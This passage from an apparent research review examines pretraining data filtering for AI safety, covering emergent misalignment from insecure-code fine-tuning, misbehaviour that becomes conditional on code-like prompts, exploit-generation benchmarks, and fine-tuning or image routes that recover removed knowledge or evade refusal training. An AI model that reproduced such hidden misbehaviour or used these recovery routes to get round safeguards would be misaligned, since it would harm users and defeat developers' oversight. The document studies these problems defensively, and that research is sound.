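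The same paper tested whether harmless data dilutes the effect by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers told the model to write its answer inside Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture, and some misalignment remained with only 5%. The misbehaviour had become conditional on anything that looked like programming, and further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove it.

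The text of such data may give a filter little useful information, so *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) examined what each example does to the model. Training on an example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called the gradient. The team collected harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned and computed the gradient of each answer. They also computed gradients for 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure pieces of code. An insecure example scored high if it pushed the model in a similar direction to the harmful answers.

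For a misaligned Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The method needed models that were already misaligned, and scores from one model don't always carry over to another. It is still fast enough for real use, at least on fine-tuning data. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight graphics processors, and removing the worst-scoring fifth made several models harder to jailbreak than removing examples chosen by a language-model judge. Some of the removed examples were direct coding tasks with no obvious harm.

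### Why this doesn't show that pretraining code needs filtering

The fine-tuning experiments don't support the conclusion that removing insecure code from pretraining would make models better behaved in general. GPT-4o had almost certainly learned from a great deal of vulnerable public code during pretraining, yet it behaved well on these questions until Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 more examples. Ordinary exposure to bad code had apparently not been enough to make it misbehave.

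The two kinds of data also differ in form. In the fine-tuning set, an assistant answers a user badly every time. A file on GitHub has no user or assistant, and its author was usually careless or in a hurry. Reddy and colleagues cite work that traced the features behind emergent misalignment back to pretraining documents and found that artificial question-and-answer structure, or phrasing typical of a model, seemed important for turning those features into misbehaviour. If that holds, a pretraining filter for this problem should target conversations generated by other models before old Python projects.

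Training settings may also matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that many claims about which narrow datasets cause more misalignment do not account for simple settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Pretraining differs from these small fine-tuning runs in nearly all of these settings.

Insecure code in a real corpus is always mixed with harmless material, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that such mixing can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. That gives some reason for concern, but their mixtures were still fine-tuning sets, and the insecure part still consisted of an assistant deceiving its user. None of these studies trained models from scratch with and without vulnerable code and compared their behavior outside programming. Until a study does, the better-supported reason to filter or repair vulnerable code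 is to make the programs a model writes more secure.

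## Can offensive cyber knowledge be filtered out without weakening programming?

A programmer who protects a login form and an attacker who breaks into it use much of the same knowledge. For example, explaining why the database function in the previous section needs placeholders also explains how to attack a function without them. Filtering out every such explanation might make a model less useful to attackers, but the model might also go back to writing insecure code that pastes usernames into commands.

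Other people would then bear some of the harm. Insecure code on a public website can let an attacker use the server freely, and many people deploy generated code that nobody with security experience has reviewed. A filtered model could warn users that it can't write secure code, but only if it could detect the gap in its own knowledge, and users in a hurry may ignore the warning. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving all source code out of the training data, since a model that can't program won't produce code that only looks finished. But few developers would accept that, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

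### The case for separating them

Much of what an attacker needs is of little use to someone writing an ordinary application. Application programmers have to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, but they don't need to know how attackers get past the protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically, how to use attack tools, or which flaws researchers found in a particular product last year. (Attackers value knowing about these flaws because many organisations install updates late.) On this view, a model developer could keep the training data on common mistakes and remove the other security material with little effect on the model's everyday programming.

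The argument also depends on a filter being able to recognise the offensive material. *RedSage* (2026) gives this some support. It fine-tuned a small classifier to find cybersecurity text in web data, which was then used to train a model for security work. A developer could use such a classifier to remove the text instead, but it sorts by topic, so it would remove advice for defenders along with instructions for attackers.

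People who write compilers, browsers and operating systems also need the material this proposal would exclude, because they have to understand attacks to build protections against them. Records of old flaws are useful for teaching too. A filter that deleted everything citing a CVE entry, for example, would delete the notes explaining the security repairs that Jahanshahi and Mockus found. Filtering tokens instead of documents, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, might keep the repair and drop the attack instructions beside it.

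It may still be possible to separate offensive cyber knowledge from ordinary programming. Dangerous biology also looked hard to separate from ordinary biology, yet O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it with almost no change in their model's general knowledge score. A similar result for cybersecurity would also help keep AI systems under control, because many proposals for doing so depend on computer security that a system with hacking skills might defeat.

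### Where a line might run

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides security work into three phases, a finer split than offence and defence. It tests AI models in each phase on 430 vulnerable programs taken from public databases, earlier benchmarks and hacking competitions. In the analysis phase, the model finds and explains a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash. In the exploit phase, it uses the flaw to do something an attacker would want, such as access private data.

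The middle phase is the hardest to classify, because some demonstrations are nearly harmless and others are almost finished attacks. Three security researchers therefore scored each one by how much it would give an attacker:

| Score | What the demonstration provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and that someone can trigger it |
| 2 | A limited effect, not enough for an attack by itself |
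| 3 | A strong, reusable means of attack that still needs some work |
| 4 | A working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes |

Saebo and colleagues place their main line between 2 and 3, which makes 157 of the demonstrations safe and 273 risky. To test the score, they asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working demonstration to start from:

| Model and score of the demonstration | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
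|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, score 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, score 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Demonstrations at score 4 are nearly exploits already, so their benefit is unsurprising. The middle column shows that the models succeeded in 61 of 102 cases without a demonstration, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to limit attacks by withholding demonstrations. But the models had presumably seen many public exploits in training, so this result doesn't show what a model trained on filtered data could do.

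CyberDualEval tests finished models, but a developer could adapt its distinctions to filter training data, keeping explanations and low-scoring demonstrations while removing exploits and high-scoring demonstrations. This would target the ability that most worried Anthropic about its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was concerned less about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into complete attacks.

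The labels would be difficult to get right. Pairs of Saebo and colleagues' experts gave a demonstration the same score only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on which side of the main cutoff it fell 82.4% of the time. An expert would often disagree with a judge trained on another expert's labels. Rathi and Radford report that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if pretraining uses enough computation, so this disagreement may not matter much. But filtering a corpus may be harder than the experts' task, because they knew which flaw each demonstration concerned, and a filter may get a file with no description.

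Public repositories make this worse because they use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, as Saebo and colleagues note, so a filter can't rely on a file's name. A single write-up may also explain a flaw, demonstrate it harmlessly and end with a working attack, so the developer has to choose between losing the explanation and keeping the attack.

The commercial models' refusals in the study did not help separate safer proof-of-concept requests from riskier ones. Five of the seven models refused every proof-of-concept request, including all 157 on the safe side. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer requests (93.0%) than the riskier ones (75.8%). However, 99.5% of the commercial models' refusals came from the provider's content filters or an automatic switch to another model. The refusals therefore show how cautious the providers were, and the same models might still grade documents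 well.

The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the team could check automatically. People can use these models without a provider's filter, so their developers have the most reason to care about what is in the training data.

### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

Filtering may work less well for cybersecurity than for biology, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Researchers usually rely on experiments to learn which mutations make a virus more dangerous, and a model that lacks the results may have no way to derive them. A program's behaviour, by contrast, follows from its code. A model that programs well can read the code, think of an input the programmer didn't expect, run the program and see what happens. It might rediscover a kind of attack it had never read about.

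This is a hypothesis, and the contrast with biology isn't absolute. A model could infer some dangerous biology from general science, and an attacker often needs facts that aren't in any code, such as how a company has set up its network. Some cyber skills should also be harder to rediscover than others. An exploit may require many steps, with no sign of progress until the last one works, so a model can probably work out how to find a flaw more easily than how to exploit one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a general reason to take the hypothesis seriously, which is that even after complete filtering, the safe data and the features a model learns from them can still support the harmful task.

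Developers' accounts of their own models offer some indirect evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. That would support the hypothesis. But *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests the opposite, that these skills came mainly from serious reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at cyber tasks, though this is a suspicion not based on inside information.

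Anthropic says that it did no specific cyber training for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and that any cyber skill the model has probably reflects general progress. The model still outperformed Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. In one test, Quartz (2026) reports, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, about as often as the more powerful Mythos 5 (80%), but produced 4 working exploits to Mythos 5's 13. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. The gap fits the idea that general programming skill is enough to find flaws, while exploiting them takes more specific practice. However, the two models also differ in ways other than cyber training, which could explain part of the gap.

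Anthropic had tried a more active approach with Opus 4.7 in April. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, and the model was still better at software engineering than its predecessor. This is consistent with a successful separation of the two skills, but Anthropic doesn't disclose its method, which may not have involved filtering, or compare the model with a version trained without the intervention. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described Opus 5.5 as the company's most capable cyber model yet and offered security professionals three tiers of access. The page doesn't explain how the model gained its skills.

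These cases can't settle the question, because a developer can leave out cyber exercises late in training and still pretrain on web text that describes many attacks. A proper test would pretrain models of several sizes with and without offensive cyber material, along with control models that had the same amount of random text removed. Researchers could then ask each model about known attacks and have it look for flaws in newly written programs on an isolated computer. If the hypothesis is right, the filtered models should stay behind on the questions but catch up on the new programs as they become better at programming. Letting the models run the programs in only half of the trials would show how much they learn by experimenting. Researchers should also test the same models on secure coding to measure how much the filter weakened that skill.

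### Putting security knowledge in a removable part

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained language models either without cybersecurity papers or with those papers confined to a part of the model that a developer can switch off, while keeping ordinary code in the main training data.

Their method, GRAM, adds a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each restricted subject. The layer's main block, called the core, is always on. The output for an input *x* is

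output = core(x) + m₁ module₁(x) + m₂ module₂(x) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a security paper, both the core and the security module process it. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the core learned from such papers only about half the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module. A developer can switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved security researchers, much as Anthropic now offers them different levels of access. Five different combinations of abilities would take five training runs with ordinary filtering, but GRAM needs only one.

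The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, general scientific papers and code in every language except Lisp. The restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. GRAM did about as well as separately filtered models at keeping the wanted abilities and removing the others. In further models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering had a greater effect on the removed subjects as the models grew, but the loss on the core data stayed small.

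GRAM did better than filtering when the team hid half of the labels to imitate a judge that misses a lot of relevant text. The filtered model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. With GRAM, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the module rather than the core.

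These results are encouraging for separation in general but are weaker evidence that hacking can be separated from programming. The main figures are averages over several subjects, and the team measured only how well the models predict text, so it is unclear whether a model without the security module still writes secure programs. The security data consisted of academic papers on security, networking and operating systems. Many of these would help an honest programmer, and the web pages and code in the core may well have included exploits. The experiment therefore separated a collection of papers from the rest of the data, which is easier than separating attack from defence. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

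Their test of durability was also mild. They fine-tuned on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and acknowledge that a better-supplied attacker could probably recover some of the ability even from a filtered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* used a method related to removable modules to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied the approach to larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, but removed behaviours instead of knowledge.

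### A test on protein sequences

Like source code, protein sequences are training data written in symbols rather than prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and researchers use it to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

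In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

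Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. The team scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

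The average hides large differences between viruses, so a developer who checked only the average might think that the filter had weakened the model on every virus. For mutations, retroviruses were the only family in which the team could be confident that the largest model had become worse. Its score for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues note that the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so the filter had more ability to remove.

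Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The computation needed rose with model size, so the attack could become expensive for much larger models. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

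Even permitted data restored some of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its score for viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the non-viral data didn't fully replace what the filter had removed.

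These results come from one model design and one training run per model, and they measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Still, some of them should apply to code. CyberDualEval took 135 of its tasks from a public database of working exploits, so an attacker who wanted to retrain a filtered open-weight model could easily find material. The price estimate is less likely to apply to code models, because many have far more than 3 billion parameters and the estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. Training on ordinary programming exercises might also restore part of a filtered model's hacking ability, as training on non-viral measurements restored some predictive ability for viruses.

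The comparison is weaker for the filter itself. Biologists have recorded which organism each protein comes from, so the team could select viral proteins from a database and search for similar sequences. No such record separates an exploit from a security test. Removing some viral families also had little effect on the models' ability with others, which suggests that knowledge of one family contributes little to another. Programming skills probably overlap much more, so a model trained without exploits would still know a great deal that helps it write them. It could also test its guesses by running a program, whereas a protein model can't run a laboratory experiment. For these reasons, a cyber filter would probably protect less than the protein filter did, even before anyone fine-tuned the model.

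## If the text is filtered but the images are not, does the knowledge come back?

Suppose a developer filters a text corpus to remove papers on making viruses more dangerous, then also trains the model to answer questions about pictures. If the pictures include a scan of one of those papers, a filter that only processes text files will miss it. O'Brien and colleagues used a filter to keep such knowledge out of a text model, but they left multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, to future work.

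### Two ways to combine pictures and text

A developer can build a vision-language model by joining existing parts. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) describe the usual three in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*: an image encoder *V*, which turns a picture into numbers; a projection layer *P*, which converts those numbers into a form the language model can use; and a finished language model *L*.

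answer = L(question, P(V(picture)))

LLaVA, a widely used open model of this kind, uses CLIP as its encoder. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP's weights fixed while they trained the other parts to work with it.

The alternative is to pretrain one model on images and text together. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) gives Chameleon and Emu3 as examples. Some models of this kind also generate images, so their training includes predicting images.

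What a model learns from a scanned page depends on what it has to predict. A joined model normally trains only on its text output. If the caption is "a page from a scientific journal", the model gets no practice predicting the words on the page. But if the task is to transcribe the page, the correct answer is the text of the forbidden paper, and the model trains on it almost as if nobody had filtered the text. The developer can prevent this by running the text filter on the transcriptions. That isn't enough if the model also learns to generate images, because it then has to predict the page itself.

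Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much a model learns from writing it doesn't have to predict. They printed a number on each portrait and trained a model to name the person, a task for which the number was irrelevant. After 100 passes through the data, the model's prediction error distinguished a person's own number from someone else's about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attempts to make the model state the number almost never worked. At least in this small fine-tuning experiment, writing in an input picture seems to leave a faint trace but not usable knowledge.

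Generated captions can bring back knowledge that was filtered from the text, because they may copy out most of a diagram's labels, as one did for MONET's plant diagram. If the text filter ran before captioning, those labels enter the training data unchecked.

A film of a laboratory technique can show things that a paper leaves out, such as how to hold a pipette or when to stop shaking a flask. A model that learns from the frames and a caption like "a scientist mixes two liquids" probably learns little about the technique. A video generator has to predict the movements, so it could learn to show the technique without being able to explain it. The narration can pass on knowledge too, unless someone transcribes and filters it.

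In a joined model, the encoder may have been trained on the removed subject before the developer filtered anything. CLIP learned from pictures with short captions, so it can associate a photograph of a machine with the machine's name. It is much less likely to have learned a twenty-step procedure, because few captions contain one. Training on all modalities together avoids this problem only if the developer doesn't start from an existing encoder.

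### Recognising, describing and explaining

A model may recognise a gas centrifuge, a machine used to enrich uranium, without knowing how to build one. To recognise it, the model must have learned which pictures go with the name. It needs only ordinary words to describe it, such as "rows of tall metal cylinders joined by pipes", but explaining how to build one takes engineering knowledge, which comes mostly from technical text and diagrams.

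A text filter for weapons knowledge is meant to stop a model from explaining how to make weapons, so it hasn't necessarily failed if the model can still name the centrifuge in a photograph. For other harms, recognition itself is the problem. A model that identifies a stranger from a photograph invades that person's privacy, even if it knows nothing else about them.

A model's ability to draw an image from memory is also separate from its ability to describe it. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked both against lists of details and found that the drawings got about 6% of the details wrong and the descriptions about 45%. For example, the description of the poster for the second Harry Potter film had Harry holding a wand instead of a sword.

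To check that this wasn't specific to one commercial system, the researchers trained two open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. They changed only the language-model part, so whatever the models learned had to be stored there. Both models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories most of the time, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

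A model that fails every written question about a device might therefore still be able to draw a labelled diagram of it, so a text-only test could miss dangerous knowledge. But knowledge that a model acquires by learning to draw may not appear in its written answers. Aerni and colleagues suggest that the direction of training matters, since a web page is more likely to show a film's title next to its poster than next to a detailed description of the poster.

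### From pictures to text questions

Wen and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction, from pictures to words, and far more of the knowledge carried over. They invented 100 people, each with a name, many portraits and many written descriptions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model, to name people from either the portraits or the descriptions, and tested it with new examples of both:

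| Trained on | Correct when given a description | Correct when given a portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Portraits | 62–68% | 100% |

The model trained on portraits named these people from written descriptions about two times in three, although it had never been given such descriptions before. This is the most relevant evidence on whether unfiltered images can undo a text filter. Knowledge transferred less easily from text to images. Larger versions of Gemma were more accurate overall, but the share of knowledge that transferred hardly changed.

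Extra training on captioned portraits of other invented people helped the knowledge carry over, while captioned everyday photographs did not. Nobody has tested whether this applies to science, but if it does, harmless biology pictures with good captions could help a model use what it learned from dangerous pictures when it answers in words.

The researchers also tested whether a model could link two facts. They taught one model to name people from portraits and, separately, to give each named person's favourite number. When shown a new portrait and asked for the person's favourite number, the model was right 65% of the time, although it was nearly perfect at each step alone. A model that learned to recognise a machine from pictures and learned how it works from text might also fail to connect the two.

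The 62–68% should not be read as a forecast for filtered models, for two reasons. First, linking a face to a name is a recognition task, and a method for making something is much harder to learn from a picture. Second, every portrait in the training data came with the name as the correct answer. A developer who filtered captions as well as documents would remove many such answers, so a model would learn much less from the pictures.

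### Does text-only unlearning protect a vision-language model?

Researchers have more often studied the related question of whether training a finished model further on text alone also changes its answers about images. They use either refusal training or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour. Both differ from data filtering, which removes examples before the model is trained. An unlearned model has already learned from those examples and may keep some of the knowledge even if certain questions no longer elicit it.

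Chakraborty and colleagues found that training on text alone made LLaVA much less likely to help with harmful requests. They trained only its language model, simultaneously making harmful answers less likely, making refusals more likely, and keeping answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. They tested it with attacks that combine text with a picture, such as a request for help smuggling "the objects in the image" onto a plane. The share of harmful answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures did not fall.

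They also tried unlearning with pictures, which took more than six times as long and left harmful-answer rates of 28.5% and 21.0%. They conclude that multimodal unlearning adds nothing, but the picture dataset was small and covered only one type of attack, as they partly acknowledge. Ordinary refusal training on a more varied picture dataset lowered the rates to 7.9% and 6.8%, so variety may matter more than whether the examples include pictures.

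The experiment measured whether the model would give a harmful answer, not whether it still had the knowledge needed to give one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, and their results are much less encouraging. They chose 250 real people, places, films and other subjects that several vision-language models could recognise by name and by picture. They made the models unlearn facts about these subjects, using either text alone or text and pictures, then asked for each fact once by name and once with a picture. For example, they asked where Taylor Swift was born, and where the person in a photograph of her was born.

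The unlearning method that removed the most gave these results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model:

| Unlearning data | Correct when the question names the subject | Correct when the question shows a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text and pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only unlearning cut accuracy by 41% on questions that named the person but by only 14% on questions that showed a picture. The model then said it didn't know a singer's exact birthplace when asked about her by name, but correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her photograph. Unlearning with pictures carried over better to text questions, but still incompletely. The pattern was the same for all four methods tested and for a model four times as large.

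*MMUnlearner* (2025) describes a method that deliberately makes this separation. In one example, the model gives the wrong profession for a person in a picture but still gives her correct year of birth when asked about her by name.

The results for refusal and knowledge are compatible. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests whatever form they take, but whether it recalls a fact about Taylor Swift may depend on how the question identifies her. Refusals can still have gaps. Aerni and colleagues taught a model that "secondary balance units" means feet, then trained it with text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the phrase, and it could still draw feet.

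Liu and colleagues' result doesn't mean that text filtering would fail in the same way. Their model had already learned the singer's birthplace, and the photograph was another way to retrieve it. If a filter had kept the birthplace out of all the text, captions included, the model couldn't have learned it from the photograph alone. A labelled diagram, however, can itself contain the fact that was filtered from the text.

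### Changing the pictures or the encoder

Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, filtered the 558,000 captioned images that LLaVA's developers used to connect its image encoder to its language model. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images as unsafe. A language model then reviewed LlavaGuard's written explanations and confirmed 7,111 of the images as unsafe. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. After accounting for overlap, the team deleted 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the data.

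These totals imply that the image and caption filters both flagged only 472 pairs (7,111 + 892 − 7,531). The caption filter alone would have removed 12% of the deleted pairs. Nobody checked the deleted pairs systematically, so some flags may be wrong, but a text filter would evidently have left most of the flagged images in place.

The team released the cleaned data without training a model on it, so the work doesn't show whether the filter changes a model's behaviour. Training one would only partly answer the question, because LLaVA's encoder and language model were each trained on much larger collections before this stage.

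A developer who can't retrain the encoder from scratch can modify it, as with ShieldCLIP. Its forerunner, Safe-CLIP, matched each unsafe picture or caption to a safe partner chosen in advance, but some partners were a poor match. For example, the dataset paired "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with a caption about a cake and fruit. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) blame such pairs for part of the damage to the encoder, whose accuracy at recognising ordinary things without task-specific training fell by about 22%.

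SafeR-CLIP instead searches for the safe caption closest in meaning, in this case one about a child sitting at a table with food. For an unsafe picture, one part of its training reduces

loss = log(1 + exp(similarity to unsafe caption − similarity to safe caption))

The loss falls as the picture's representation moves away from the gun and towards the meal. Unlike Safe-CLIP, this method doesn't also push the picture away from every other safe caption in the batch, many of which might describe it well. Yousaf and colleagues report recovering up to 8% in accuracy over earlier methods with comparable safety.

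In a vision-language model, an encoder like this should make unsafe pictures harder to recognise. Poppi and colleagues put their modified encoder into LLaVA and report fewer harmful outputs. But changing the encoder doesn't remove anything from the language model, which could still explain how a gun works if asked in text. These methods also target violent, sexual and similar content. A diagram of a virus experiment looks like any other biology diagram, and it is unclear what safe picture it should resemble.

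### Expert tests with pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images. Reflection tested Beam on only the other 107 and warns that the results don't apply to the whole test. A developer who checked a text filter this way would leave out 62% of the questions, including all those that might show knowledge returning through images.

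A low score on picture questions wouldn't prove that the filter worked. A model might know the biology but fail to see a faint band in a photograph of a gel. Researchers could check by replacing the picture with an accurate written description. If the score rises, the model had the knowledge but couldn't read the picture. They should also exclude pictures that contain the answer, since filtered models can still use information supplied with a question.

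### The missing experiment

To find out whether the knowledge comes back, researchers would need to train four versions of the same model from scratch, filtering only the text, only the images, both, or neither. They would then test each version on the same facts with both text and image questions. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

The table shows three possible patterns. In each cell, the first word is accuracy on text questions and the second is accuracy on image questions.

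| What the developer filtered | Text filtering transfers | Each modality needs its own filter | Both must be filtered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | High, high | High, high | High, high |
| Text only | Low, low | Low, high | High, high |
| Images only | High, high | High, low | High, high |
| Both | Low, low | Low, low | Low, low |

In the last pattern, the model can learn enough from either text or images to answer both kinds of question, so it can still answer both when only one source is filtered.

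Real results will probably be less tidy. For each kind of question, researchers can calculate how much more the two filters achieve together than the sum of what they achieve separately:

extra effect = (N − B) − [(N − T) + (N − I)]

Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither text nor images filtered, 65% with only text filtered, 67% with only images filtered, and 35% with both filtered. Filtering text alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and filtering images alone lowers it by 3, but filtering both lowers it by 35. That is 27 points more than the two separate drops combined, which is strong evidence that the filters work well only in combination. In the other two patterns, this extra effect would be close to zero.

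For some image questions, filtering both text and images could have little more effect than filtering either one alone. These questions require the model to recognise a machine, which it learned from pictures, and then explain its use, which it learned from text, so either filter could prevent a correct answer.

Wen and colleagues' results correspond roughly to the two middle rows. The model they trained only on portraits resembles one with filtered text, and it still answered about two thirds of the text questions. The model they trained only on descriptions resembles one with filtered images, and it answered about a third of the image questions. The results fall somewhere between separate filters and joint filtering, but only for names and faces that the researchers taught directly.

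The full experiment would need clear rules about what counts as text. Captions, subtitles and transcriptions should go through the text filter, while writing inside a picture should count as part of the image. Otherwise, the model trained on filtered text could relearn a removed paper from its transcription, and the result wouldn't show whether the images had restored the knowledge. Every version of the model also needs an image encoder trained from scratch.

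As in the audio experiment proposed earlier, all versions should train on the same amount of data, with several training runs each. Researchers should also test recognition, description and explanation separately. Medicine, which Rathi and Radford used as a harmless stand-in, would suit the experiment well because it has many labelled diagrams, scanned textbooks and filmed procedures. Running it with both joined models and models trained on everything together would double the number of versions to eight.

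Finally, researchers could take the model whose text was filtered but whose images were not, fine-tune it on harmless medical pictures, and repeat the text questions. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the removed biology knowledge. But if the model has already learned something from unfiltered pictures, harmless captioned ones might help it put that knowledge into words.

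## What does filtering cost in computation, useful data and representation?

If a model can learn the removed knowledge from an unfiltered modality, the developer has to filter every modality, and nearly all the data the filters process will be harmless. Suppose a corpus has a billion images, of which 0.1%, or one million, are harmful. A filter with a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 940,000 harmful images and misses 60,000. It also removes about 50 million of the 999 million harmless images, or about 53 for each harmful image it catches.

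Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. To see how steeply, assume that the filter's scores for harmful images follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmless images follow a lower one with the same spread. The two rates above then fix the distance between the curves, and the other thresholds follow:

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Harmful images missed | Harmless images removed |
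|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 456,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 81% | 191,000 | 10 million |
| 5% | 94% | 60,000 | 50 million |
| 20% | 99.1% | 9,000 | 200 million |

Raising a filter's false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% discards about 34 more harmless images for each additional harmful one caught. Raising it from 5% to 20% discards nearly 3,000 more for each additional harmful one.

Removing acceptable images can still be reasonable. In 2022, OpenAI described filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The filters removed about 5% of several hundred million captioned images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. The company preferred this error because it could teach the model more later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. It also removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and people slightly preferred the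 pictures from the resulting model, so losing many images evidently does little damage when similar ones remain.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the threshold. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four judges over the same 7.94 million images, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, ShieldGemma 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. A judge that flags more images doesn't necessarily catch more harm, since Llama Guard 3 had missed nearly all the unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test.

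### A cheap filter followed by a costly judge

A developer can avoid many of these losses by sending flagged images to a second, more accurate judge. If the first stage catches a share *d₁* of harmful items and the second catches a share *d₂* of the harmful items it receives, then

detection rate = d₁ × d₂

cost per item = c₁ + q × c₂

where *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of judging one item at each stage, and *q* is the share of items that the first stage passes on. The table applies this to the billion images. It assumes that the judge catches 95% of harmful images, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, costs 100 times as much per image as the cheap filter, and makes errors unrelated to the filter's.

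| Method | Cost (cheap filter alone = 1) | Detection rate | Harmless images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone, 5% false positives | 1 | 94% | 50 million |
| Judge alone | 100 | 95% | 20 million |
| Cheap filter at 5%, then judge | 6 | 89% | 1 million |
| Cheap filter at 20%, then judge | 21 | 94% | 4 million |

With a loose first stage, the combination catches as many harmful images as the low-compute filter alone and removes about a twelfth as many harmless ones. The improvement will be smaller in practice because different models often misclassify the same images.

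Clips that the first stage misses never reach the judge. For example, the transcript classifier that Luo and colleagues used to preselect clips seldom picked out sexually explicit speech, so they had to use a word list to find another 600 clips.

Checking flagged items doesn't reveal what a filter has missed. OpenAI had people label images that a deliberately loose classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find harmful images the classifier had missed, the company trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data, noted which known harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the corpus for similar ones. Like the check on MONET, this finds only images that resemble known harmful ones.

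### Computation by modality

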